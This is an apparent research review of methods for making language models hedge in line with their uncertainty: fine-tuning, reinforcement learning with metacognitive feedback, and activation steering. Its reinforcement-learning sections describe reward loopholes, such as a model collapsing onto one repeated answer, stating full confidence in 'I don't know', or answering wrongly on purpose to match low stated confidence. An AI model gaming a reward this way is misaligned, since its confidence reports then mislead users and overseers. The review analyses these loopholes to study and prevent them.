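Training used 5,654 questions from PopQA, and testing used 932 others. Generating the data for both versions took 15 hours, and tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip. The three models were OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tulu3-8B, each taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training.

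### Why the answers should stay the same

A hedge is faithful only if it matches the uncertainty of the model that uses it. If training a model to hedge also changed how often it gives each answer, its hedges would match its uncertainty from before training. For example, training the model only on its most common answer, 1871, would teach it to give 1871 almost every time, and "likely" would then be too weak.

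FUT avoids this by keeping every sampled answer in proportion. Before the hedges are added, six of the ten answers name 1871. Afterwards, six of the ten still name 1871. The extra words change how each answer sounds, but not how many there are of each. If p(a) is the probability that the original model gives answer a, the target for the tuned model is

probability of a, with any hedge = p(a).

Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make its training examples as probable as possible, which pushes it to give each answer as often as it appears in them. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the tuned model would give 1871 exactly as often as before.

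In practice, the answers can drift in several ways. The rewriting model might alter a claim while adding the hedge, and three passes over a limited dataset won't produce a perfect fit. Eikema and colleagues also stratified the training data across ten confidence bins to balance it. If that means they kept similar numbers of examples from each bin, they would have dropped many one-off answers and kept more of the common ones, which would shift the model towards the answers it already gave most often.

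To measure the drift, they drew 20 samples from OLMo2 13B before and after tuning, grouped answers with the same meaning and compared each group's share of the samples. The measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If the engraver's three years had shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 before tuning and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 after it, the distance would be 0.10. Two sets of samples from the same model also differ by chance, so they used the distance between two such sets as a baseline.

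Tuning changed the answers little more than chance did, and the appended version changed them less than asking the original model to hedge. But the test is weakest where the model is most uncertain. If a model gives 20 different answers to a question, a second set of 20 will look almost entirely different even if the model hasn't changed, so a real shift would be hard to see. The automatic grouping was also imperfect, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on ten questions that Eikema and colleagues grouped by hand.

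### Results on three sets of questions

The table shows cMFG on PopQA, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Model | Plain question | Request to hedge | FUT, interwoven | FUT, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Interwoven hedges worked better than appended ones for every model. Eikema and colleagues suggest that interwoven hedges read more naturally and so are easier to learn. On Tulu3-8B, appended hedges worked no better than asking the model to hedge.

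They then tested OLMo2 13B, without further training, on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For a numerical version, they attached a small network to the language model and trained both to predict the confidence of an answer as a number.

| OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| cMFG, plain question | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| cMFG, interwoven | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
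| cMFG, appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| cMFG, numerical | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy, plain question | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy, interwoven | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy, appended | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The scores barely fell on the new datasets, even though the original model is right almost three times as often on TriviaQA as on PopQA. Accuracy dropped by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The accuracy measure only checks whether a reference answer appears somewhere in the reply, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen was the director" would count as correct if Allen was the director.

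The choice of hedge words made little difference. A second set, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", scored 0.80, as did a random mixture of the two sets. The gain did not depend on greedy decoding either. Ordinary sampling scored 0.76, and sampling from only the most probable tokens scored 0.80.

All these scores apply to a reader who uses the training table's scale. The judge's instructions include example ratings of 0.2 for "almost impossible", 0.3 for "unlikely" and 0.4 for "somewhat doubtful", which are the upper ends of the ranges in the table. For the second set of hedges, Eikema and colleagues added the new words to the instructions. Their own ratings of 100 tuned answers had a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5's, but they based theirs on the same review. The scores show that the model learned the scale, but its hedges would be less informative to readers who interpret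 the words differently.

### How much of the gain comes from better placement?

Part of this gain could come from moderate wording alone. Eikema and colleagues did not run a shuffle test, but they report how often OLMo2 13B used each hedge on PopQA, which is enough to estimate what one would show.

When hedges are assigned at random, the expected score is the average of the scores the model would get if it always used the same hedge, weighted by how often it actually uses each one. The table shows this calculation for the interwoven version, using the earlier formula for constant wording and taking each hedge to mean the midpoint of its range.

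| Hedge | Share of answers | Decisiveness | Score if used every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Impossible" | 33.9% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "Almost impossible" | 20.3% | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| "Unlikely" | 3.0% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| "Somewhat doubtful" | 15.9% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| "Possible" | 7.2% | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| "Likely" | 6.4% | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| "Quite likely" | 3.0% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| "Very likely" | 7.5% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
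| "Certain" | 1.8% | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The shares add up to 99.0%, and dividing by that total gives a weighted average of 0.63. The tuned model scored 0.78, so about 0.15 of its gain over the original model's 0.52 comes from putting the hedges on the right answers. The other 0.11 comes from no longer sounding certain about everything.

The estimate assumes that confidence is evenly spread within each bin and that the judge rates each hedge at the middle of its range. With the slightly higher ratings in the judge's instructions, the shuffled score would be 0.65. If the judge rated "impossible" as exactly 0, the score would be 0.62. The gain from placement is therefore about 0.13 to 0.16, which is much stronger evidence of faithful hedging than the published results for prompting.

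The same calculation changes the ranking of the three versions.

| Version | cMFG on PopQA | Same wording, shuffled | Gain from placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwoven | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Appended | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Numerical | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The numerical version has the highest cMFG but places its estimates less well than the interwoven version places its hedges. Its higher score comes from avoiding extremes. Only 1% of its predictions were 0.1 or lower and none were above 0.8, so it could not give full confidence even to an answer the model always repeats.

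### Calling an answer impossible

The interwoven model labeled 34% of its PopQA answers impossible and another 20% almost impossible. When it was asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one of its samples was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Other samples named Bryan Elsley, David Burrows and Penny Marshall, each with a hedge.

The hedge is right in one sense, since each name makes up only a small share of the model's answers. But "impossible" normally means that the speaker has a reason to rule something out, and here the model has only failed to settle on an answer. A user who asks for a director and reads that it can't be Roger Michell may rule him out, even though the model has no evidence against him.

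Like readers, a judge can take such hedges as denials. To measure confidence, Eikema and colleagues had to tell the judge to strip phrases like "it is impossible that" before comparing two answers. Otherwise, it could treat an answer hedged with "almost impossible" as contradicting a sample that named the same person.

Nine comparisons are also too few to justify such a strong word. If the model gives an answer 10% of the time, the chance that none of the nine other samples agrees with it is 0.9⁹, or 39%. For an answer it gives 20% of the time, the chance is still 13%. Repeated answers within a set of ten don't average out this error, because every copy of 1871 gets the same count and therefore the same hedge.

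Putting the hedge first may also change which answer the user sees. Suppose a model gives 1871 in 30% of its answers and spreads the rest over many years, each with at most a few percent. Greedy decoding of the original model would probably give 1871. After tuning, about 30% of replies should begin "It is unlikely" and most of the others "It is impossible". Greedy decoding would then begin with "It is impossible" and name one of the rarer years. The hedge would be faithful, but the answer would be worse than the original model's.

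All the interwoven examples in the paper begin with the hedge, so this could happen often on hard questions. The appended version avoids the problem by giving the answer first. It lost less accuracy than the interwoven version on PopQA (0.5 points against 1.7) but slightly more on the other two datasets. If the problem exists, its overall effect on accuracy is small. An easy way to test for it would be to put the answer before the hedge within a single sentence ("1871 is a likely year").

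### Errors on questions the model is sure about

On 94 of the 932 PopQA questions, the interwoven model was less faithful than the original, and the largest drops came on questions where the model was highly confident. "Very likely" appeared in 27% of these cases, compared with 7.5% of all answers. Eikema and colleagues suggest that such phrases overstate the model's certainty, but under the scoring formula they seem to understate it.

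An unhedged answer has a decisiveness of 1. If a hedged version of the same answer still sounds too certain, its decisiveness lies between the confidence and 1, so it is at least as faithful as the unhedged answer. A hedge can lower faithfulness only by making the answer sound less certain than the model is. For instance, if all 20 samples agree and the model says "very likely", its faithfulness is about 0.9 instead of 1. So unless tuning changed the answer or its confidence, these 94 cases are needless hedges, and many of them are mild.

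More serious errors were less common and included both too little and too much confidence. Faithfulness was below 0.5 on 50 questions. In 13 of these, the model called its answer impossible although more than half of its samples were compatible with it. In 15, it used "quite likely", "very likely" or "certain" for an answer that most of its samples contradicted. The appended version had 196 scores below 0.5, and 72% of them were for answers labelled "impossible" or "almost impossible".

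### Other models and longer answers

Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, and at least 98% of the answers contained a single claim. In their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues reran the method on four other models and ten datasets, which included mathematics and reading comprehension as well as short questions. They used the official code and the recommended search for training settings. Their scores are labeled cMFG*, although some may be ordinary cMFG.

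| Model | PopQA, before → after | Ten-dataset average, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.32 |

The gains are smaller than those Eikema and colleagues reported, and on PopQA, the dataset used for training, two of the models got worse. The Qwen averages before tuning also include an implausible score of 0.06 or 0.07 on one set of science questions. Without that dataset, Qwen3-8B's improvement shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.08. Tuning could also sharply lower scores on longer problems. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.50 to 0.28 on competition mathematics.

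The two studies aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues used a different judge, gave half credit when the judge couldn't decide whether a sample agreed, and added a metacognitive prompt that wasn't part of the training. They also used FUT as a baseline for their own method. But they first replicated the main original experiments, so a faulty rerun probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The results may depend on the model, or on asking questions in the same form as in training.

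The rerun also produced hedged non-answers. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the tuned Llama model replied, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." This probably happens because "I don't know" contradicts none of the other samples, so FUT can give it a high confidence and a firm hedge. Leaving refusals out of the training data, or leaving them unhedged, would remove the problem.

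Liu and colleagues found the hedges and sentence structures repetitive, especially in longer replies. A paragraph of ten sentences that all begin "It is likely that" would be tiresome even if each one were accurate. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that longer texts will need more careful ways of separating claims and choosing hedges.

### Labels that go out of date

FUT's labels describe a model's uncertainty when they were made, and further training changes what the model knows. If new training data includes the engraver's baptism record, the model may start to give 1871 every time. The example that called 1871 "likely" would then train it to hedge an answer it now gives consistently. Training can also make a model less certain of a fact, so that an old "certain" label overstates its confidence.

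Developers need examples to teach a model to hedge, but fixed examples go out of date because the right hedge depends on what the model can answer correctly at the time. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. Training on outdated examples makes the model hedge on questions it can answer and sound confident on questions it can't.

FUT reduces the problem during tuning because it trains the model to keep its answers unchanged. After later training, the model's hedges should adjust by themselves if it has learned to detect how much its own answers vary, but not if it has learned a shortcut, such as hedging on any question about an obscure film. Yona and colleagues warn that models may pick up such a hedging style without detecting their own uncertainty.

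The transfer to Natural Questions and TriviaQA doesn't rule out a shortcut such as hedging more on obscure subjects, because those tend to produce scattered answers in any dataset. The sampled replies are better evidence against such a shortcut. When OLMo2 13B answered the same question about the film *Anything Else* several times, it attached "very likely" to Woody Allen as the director but "almost impossible" to another name. A rule based only on the question would have produced the same hedge for both answers.

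A direct test would be to teach a tuned model some new facts in unhedged text and check whether it then hedges less about them. Eikema and colleagues did not try this. Until someone does, the safe course is to sample and relabel after each round of training, which takes less than a day on one chip for a model of this size.

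## Can reinforcement learning improve faithful hedging?

Reinforcement learning has produced the highest faithfulness scores so far. Liu and colleagues (June 2026) used it to raise the average scores of four small open models over ten tasks from 0.52–0.60 to 0.82–0.84. Some of the gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning beforehand. The reward also has a loophole, because a model can earn it by giving the same answer every time.

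Reinforcement learning also avoids the outdated labels of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, since it measures the model's confidence again as training goes on.

### Scoring a group of answers

Liu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of answers to a question and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

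In their version, the model writes 32 answers to each question and states its confidence in every sentence as a number from 0.00 to 1.00. GRPO already samples many answers, so the same answers can be used to estimate intrinsic confidence. Qwen3-32B judges whether they are consistent. Each answer's reward is a weighted sum.

| What the reward measures | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match with intrinsic confidence | 1 − (stated − intrinsic)², averaged over sentences | 12 |
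| Match with correctness | 1 − (average stated − correctness)² | 1 |
| Correctness | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 |
| Format | 1 if perfect, with penalties for errors | 3 |

The smaller rewards protect accuracy and keep the output readable. In early experiments on PopQA, dropping the correctness reward cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.27. Lowering the main reward's weight from 12 to 8 reduced the faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.52, and raising it to 25 reduced the score to 0.57.

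### Adding the model's own judgment

The full method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also rewards a model for knowing how well it has done. After each answer, a separate prompt asks the model how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its true confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose stated confidence lies within 0.1 of the intrinsic confidence:

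Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the program multiplies the difference by 1 + Z, so an accurate self-judgment can nearly double it. Answers below the average get no adjustment.

Suppose the engraver's group has only four answers and 1871 is the correct year. The table shows each answer's points relative to the group's average. The totals include the two correctness rewards, and the format points cancel out because all four answers follow the format.

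| Answer, stated confidence | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness points | Predicted share | Points after adjustment | Total without adjustment | Total with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871, 0.90 | 0.60 | +1.12 | 0.9 | +1.33 | +1.90 | +2.11 |
| 1871, 0.60 | 0.60 | +2.20 | 0.9 | +4.37 | +2.83 | +5.00 |
| 1873, 0.30 | 0.25 | +2.17 | 0.4 | +3.55 | +1.87 | +3.26 |
| 1868, 0.95 | 0.15 | −5.48 | 0.9 | −5.48 | −6.59 | −6.59 |

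The first answer gets 12 × (1 − 0.3²) = 10.92 points for faithfulness, 1.12 above the group's average of 9.80. Its stated confidence is 0.3 too high, which makes the actual share 0. The model predicted 0.9, so Z is only 0.19. The adjustment lowers this overconfident but correct answer from slightly above the faithful but wrong 1873 to well below it.

The adjustment may help without any self-knowledge, simply because it gives good answers more weight than bad ones whatever the model predicts. A test with fixed or shuffled values of Z would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. They did find that replacing 1 + Z with Z, 2 + Z or 4 + Z lowered Llama's average score from 0.84 to 0.69, 0.76 and 0.71, respectively, so the size of the multiplier matters.

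They also found that Z rose during training, which they interpret as better self-assessment. But Z would rise even if the model always predicted a close match, because its stated confidence was getting closer to its intrinsic confidence.

### Choosing the training questions

Liu and colleagues use similar self-judgments to pick training examples, a method they call metacognitive data selection. Before training, the model answers each candidate question, hedging if it is uncertain, and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. The training set consists of the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

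With RLMF, this selection gave average scores of 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for randomly chosen questions. (Some of the paper's tables list 0.80 for Llama with random questions, but the ten scores for that setup average 0.78.) Choosing the questions on which the model's measured faithfulness was worst did no better than random choice for Llama, and it did worse for Qwen3-8B.

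Training on a mix of the highest-rated and lowest-rated questions seems to balance two errors. In tests with standard reinforcement learning, training on the highest-rated questions left Llama overconfident when its samples disagreed, and training on the lowest-rated ones left it underconfident when they agreed. The mix scored only slightly higher, at 0.77 against 0.75 for either group alone. On PopQA itself, training on the lowest-rated questions alone worked slightly better than the mix.

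### From numbers to words

The trained model outputs a numerical confidence for each sentence, and a second stage turns these numbers into hedges. Liu and colleagues grouped hedges in steps of 0.05 by the average confidence people assigned to them, using ratings from Fagen-Ulmschneider and from Tao and colleagues. For each sentence, a program draws 20 hedges that match the model's number. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then rewrites the answer with suitable hedges from these draws, following a description of the audience and style.

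They give two reasons for keeping the stages separate. First, a developer can change the style without repeating the expensive training. Second, reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases, and this repetition doesn't lower faithfulness scores. Using numbers avoids the problem because repeating them doesn't hurt the prose.

Rewriting the numbers as words lowered scores only slightly. Llama's average went from 0.84 with numbers to 0.82 with words, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at 0.83. Using Qwen3-8B as the rewriter gave the same scores. One reworded answer to a question about who produced *Compliance* named Sophia Lin and included the phrase "not very confident in this answer".

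Three graduate students compared 120 sets of these replies with replies from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They preferred the reworded replies at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. Fixed sentence templates were bound to do badly on variety and naturalness. The students did not judge how well the hedges matched measured confidence.

### Results on ten tasks

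Liu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3 on PopQA, then tested them on the ten datasets from *MetaFaith*. These are PopQA, SelfAware, SimpleQA, HaluEval, MMLU, SciQ, ARC-Challenge (school science), MATH and UMWP (mathematics), and SuperGLUE (language understanding). The table gives average cMFG*. "Standard RL" is the same procedure without the self-judgment adjustment.

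| Model | Before | MetaFaith prompt | Standard RL | RLMF, numbers | RLMF, words | Accuracy, before → RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

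The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, where the standard method scored lower than no training. For the other three models the gain is 0.07, or about 9%. Models trained with the standard method often produced gibberish after unclosed formatting tags, which may explain part of Qwen3-8B's poor result.

Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation between stated and intrinsic confidence, but their scores on the older cMFG give some evidence of it, because a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence can't score above 0.75 on that measure. With RLMF, Llama scored 0.82 and Qwen3-8B 0.81 when expressing confidence in numbers, and 0.84 and 0.83 when using words. Their stated confidence must therefore rise and fall with the agreement among their samples to a fair degree. The same can't be inferred from cMFG*, which has no such ceiling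 when a model's confidence covers a narrow range.

The gains also hold on the nine tasks outside PopQA, where all four models' averages were at least 0.80. But before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had already fine-tuned each model on 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, with the model's measured intrinsic confidence as the label. They did this to teach the output format and answer length, but this step alone raised Llama's average from 0.60 to 0.72, half of its total gain.

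The step probably also widened the range of confidence values the models used. GRPO learns only from values that a model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model always states 0.95, the program has no answers with a confidence of 0.35 to reward.

RLMF without the preliminary step is a cleaner test of transfer. Llama still scored at least 0.77 on nine of the ten tasks, while Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.69. What a model learns about its confidence on PopQA therefore carries over to other tasks, but how much depends on the model.

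The models largely kept their accuracy when trained on PopQA. Training on SelfAware, HaluEval or UMWP instead gave both 8B models average faithfulness scores of 0.80 or 0.81, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to between 0.41 and 0.47.

The results are also sensitive to small changes. With a linear formula for Z instead of a squared one, Llama's average was 0.77. Formulas that penalize errors progressively more severely gave 0.62 and then 0.74. This erratic pattern suggests considerable variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also chose some settings, such as the system prompt, by comparing averages on the same ten tasks, so the final scores probably overstate performance somewhat.

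### Could a model change its samples instead of its words?

If a model answers a question with 1871 60% of the time, it can satisfy a reward for matching its stated confidence to its consistency in two ways. It can state a confidence of 0.6, or it can start answering 1871 every time and state 1.0. Answering every question with "I don't know" at a confidence of 1.0 would also get the maximum reward for faithfulness.

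In the engraver example, the answer 1868 with a stated confidence of 0.95 gets a large penalty. Training can remove this penalty by lowering the stated confidence or by making the model answer 1868 less often. While a model states high confidence in every answer, the reward therefore favors the majority answer. This stops once its stated confidence matches how often it gives each answer, because a rare answer with low confidence then gets as much faithfulness reward as a common answer with high confidence.

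*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding only agreement with the majority answer drives the most probable answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. In an experiment from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model rewarded for agreement learned to give the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems, including one for which its reasoning had already reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a milder case, in which agreement rose much faster than in training with the true answers, without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

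A term that rewards variety can prevent collapse if it is strong enough. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of a single problem and finds two thresholds for the term's strength. Below the lower one, the model always ends up with a single answer, and above the upper one it always keeps several. Between them, the outcome depends on where the model started. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also tends to narrow a model's output without any reward for agreement.

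RLMF has no reward term for variety, but its two correctness rewards discourage the model from collapsing onto a wrong answer. A wrong answer repeated every time with a confidence of 1.0 earns nothing from either reward. The same answer given rarely, with a matching confidence of 0.15, earns 0.98 for how well its confidence matches its correctness. That is small next to the 12 points for faithfulness, but both cases earn all 12, so the 0.98 can still favor the second.

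Three of the paper's results suggest that the models did not collapse. One is the older cMFG score. Liu and colleagues describe empty bins as counting 0.5, so a model that always repeated its answer and stated full confidence would score only 0.55. An average of 0.82 would require replies in more than six of the ten bins, even if every filled bin had a perfect score.

Another is the Brier score, which the paper defines as the average squared gap between intrinsic confidence and correctness. If a model always repeats itself, its intrinsic confidence is 1 and its Brier score equals its error rate. After RLMF, the error rate is 0.43 for Qwen3-8B and 0.59 for Llama, but the reported Brier scores are 0.19 and 0.26. Before training, Qwen3-8B had almost the same accuracy but a Brier score of 0.31, so training probably did change its samples, making them agree more on right answers or less on wrong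 ones.

The paper also includes 20 samples from the trained Llama model on who wrote the screenplay for the film *Blackball*. Thirteen give thirteen different names, all wrong, and the other seven are some form of "I don't know". The reply being tested was also "I don't know", with a stated confidence of 0.38 and an intrinsic confidence of 0.35. The two numbers are close, but it would be hard to express 0.38 confidence in not knowing something as a sensible hedge.

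None of this rules out a partial narrowing. A direct check would compare the number of distinct answers per question before and after training.

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025), the work most similar to RLMF, shows why that check matters. The researchers trained three open models to match their stated confidence to the probability they gave their chosen option on multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option was correct. They used direct preference optimization on pairs of responses that differed only in the stated number. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they report rank correlations across individual answers.

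| Model | Rank correlation, before → after | Average gap in percentage points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 9.9 → 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 23.0 → 48.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 38.7 → 44.0 |

Only Gemma improved. Most of its confidence values were already between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training partly just raised them. Training also changed the models' answers, even though both responses in each training pair gave the same answer. Llama's accuracy on one science test rose from 47% to 64%, while Mistral's on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%.

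*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) deliberately changes a model's samples by rewarding agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, so that the spread of the samples better indicates whether the answers are correct. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that rewards comparing stated confidence with correctness also have a loophole, because a model can learn to answer some questions wrongly and state low confidence to match.

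## Can hedging be adjusted through a model's internal activations?

To a limited extent, researchers can make a model hedge more by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. On short factual questions, this cut confident errors by about 30% on average, but much of the reduction came from refusals instead of hedges. Only people who can run the model themselves can use this method.

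### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. A direction is another list of the same length. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, a program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

If an activation were just the two numbers (2, 1), its reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If readings along a direction tend to be high when the model hedges and low when it doesn't, that direction carries information about hedging. A linear probe computes such readings. Researchers fit it by collecting many labeled activations and finding the direction whose readings best predict the labels.

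Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model writes. Adding 1.5 times the direction above gives (2.9, 2.2) and raises the reading to 3.5. Later layers compute from the changed activation, which can make phrases like "I'm not certain" more probable. Steering therefore tests whether the direction affects hedging, whereas a probe shows only a correlation.

### A direction for hedging

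Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the models questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, and told them to hedge if uncertain. A judge model rated how decisive each answer sounded. Verbal uncertainty is one minus this rating, averaged over several answers to the same question.

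They then compared the questions that drew the most doubtful answers with those that drew the most decisive ones. For each group, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

direction = mean activation (doubtful answers) − mean activation (decisive answers).

From the middle layers onwards, the two groups formed separate clusters, and the three datasets yielded similar directions. Adding the direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more decisive. A direction taken from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

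The direction may represent refusal more than hedging. The judge is instructed to give "I don't know" the maximum verbal uncertainty score of 1, but an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" only 0.4. Ji and colleagues defined the doubtful group in their steering experiments as questions with an average score of 0.9 or more, so it must have consisted mostly of questions the models declined to answer.

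### Using the mismatch to detect errors

Ji and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured their spread with semantic entropy, a measure by Kuhn and colleagues that groups answers by meaning. Its correlation with verbal uncertainty ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across the three models and datasets. The lowest correlation, for Llama on PopQA, is partly an artifact, because Llama consistently refused 31% of those questions, and identical refusals have zero entropy but maximum verbal uncertainty.

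Many wrong answers combined high entropy with decisive wording, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict errors from entropy and decisiveness. The table shows its AUROC with entropy alone and with both measures.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
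| PopQA | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.75 |

The gains were largest on PopQA, where models often refused to answer. The study did not count refusals as errors, so verbal uncertainty may have helped mainly by showing which questions a model would decline. For Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone did as well as the two measures combined.

Drawing ten samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained probes to predict both measures from the activations at the end of the question. The probes can flag a risky question before the model starts to answer. For Llama, their AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA. Using probes instead of sampling lowered the AUROC slightly on PopQA but much more on the other two.

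### Steering the hedges

For questions flagged as likely errors, Ji and colleagues steered the model along the hedging direction. The strength was the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

strength = (semantic entropy ÷ its maximum) − verbal uncertainty,

with negative values set to zero. If six of ten answers about the engraver give 1871, three give 1873 and one gives 1868, the entropy is 0.90 out of a maximum of 2.30, or 0.39. A flat answer has a verbal uncertainty of about 0, so the strength would be about 0.39. Because the strength can't be negative, the method can add doubt but never remove a needless hedge. It also depends on the question, so 1871 and the much rarer 1868 would get the same push.

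In one example, Llama correctly named the Harlem River when asked for the third river around Manhattan Island. At a strength of 0.14, it still named the river but said it was uncertain. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

The table, which includes a larger Llama model, gives results as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three datasets. A confident error is a wrong answer worded decisively. The third and fourth columns split the reduction in these errors, in percentage points, into answers that became refusals and answers that stayed wrong but gained a hedge.

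| Model | Confident errors | Became refusals | Gained a hedge | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

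For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the improvement came from refusals. Steering did raise the average correlation between wording and the spread of the samples, from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 for Mistral. Some increase was likely by design, because the researchers set the steering strength from the samples.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on the hedging direction. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same size to Llama 3.1 8B on the same flagged questions. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging direction, so random vectors produced most of the reduction. The hedging direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open (26.2% against 35.2% with random vectors) and PopQA (21.6% against 28.8%).

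Replacing the ten samples with probes weakened the method. On PopQA, confident errors fell only to 29.7%, no better than with random vectors. The average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose to 0.39, compared with 0.20 when samples set the strength. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell by only one percentage point, to 22.3%. The method therefore depends on sampling for most of its benefit on two of the three datasets.

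### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied numerical confidence instead of hedge words, and correctness instead of agreement among samples. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia.

One probe was trained to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from before it answered. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Another probe, trained on activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer (0 means a right angle and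 1 means identical directions).

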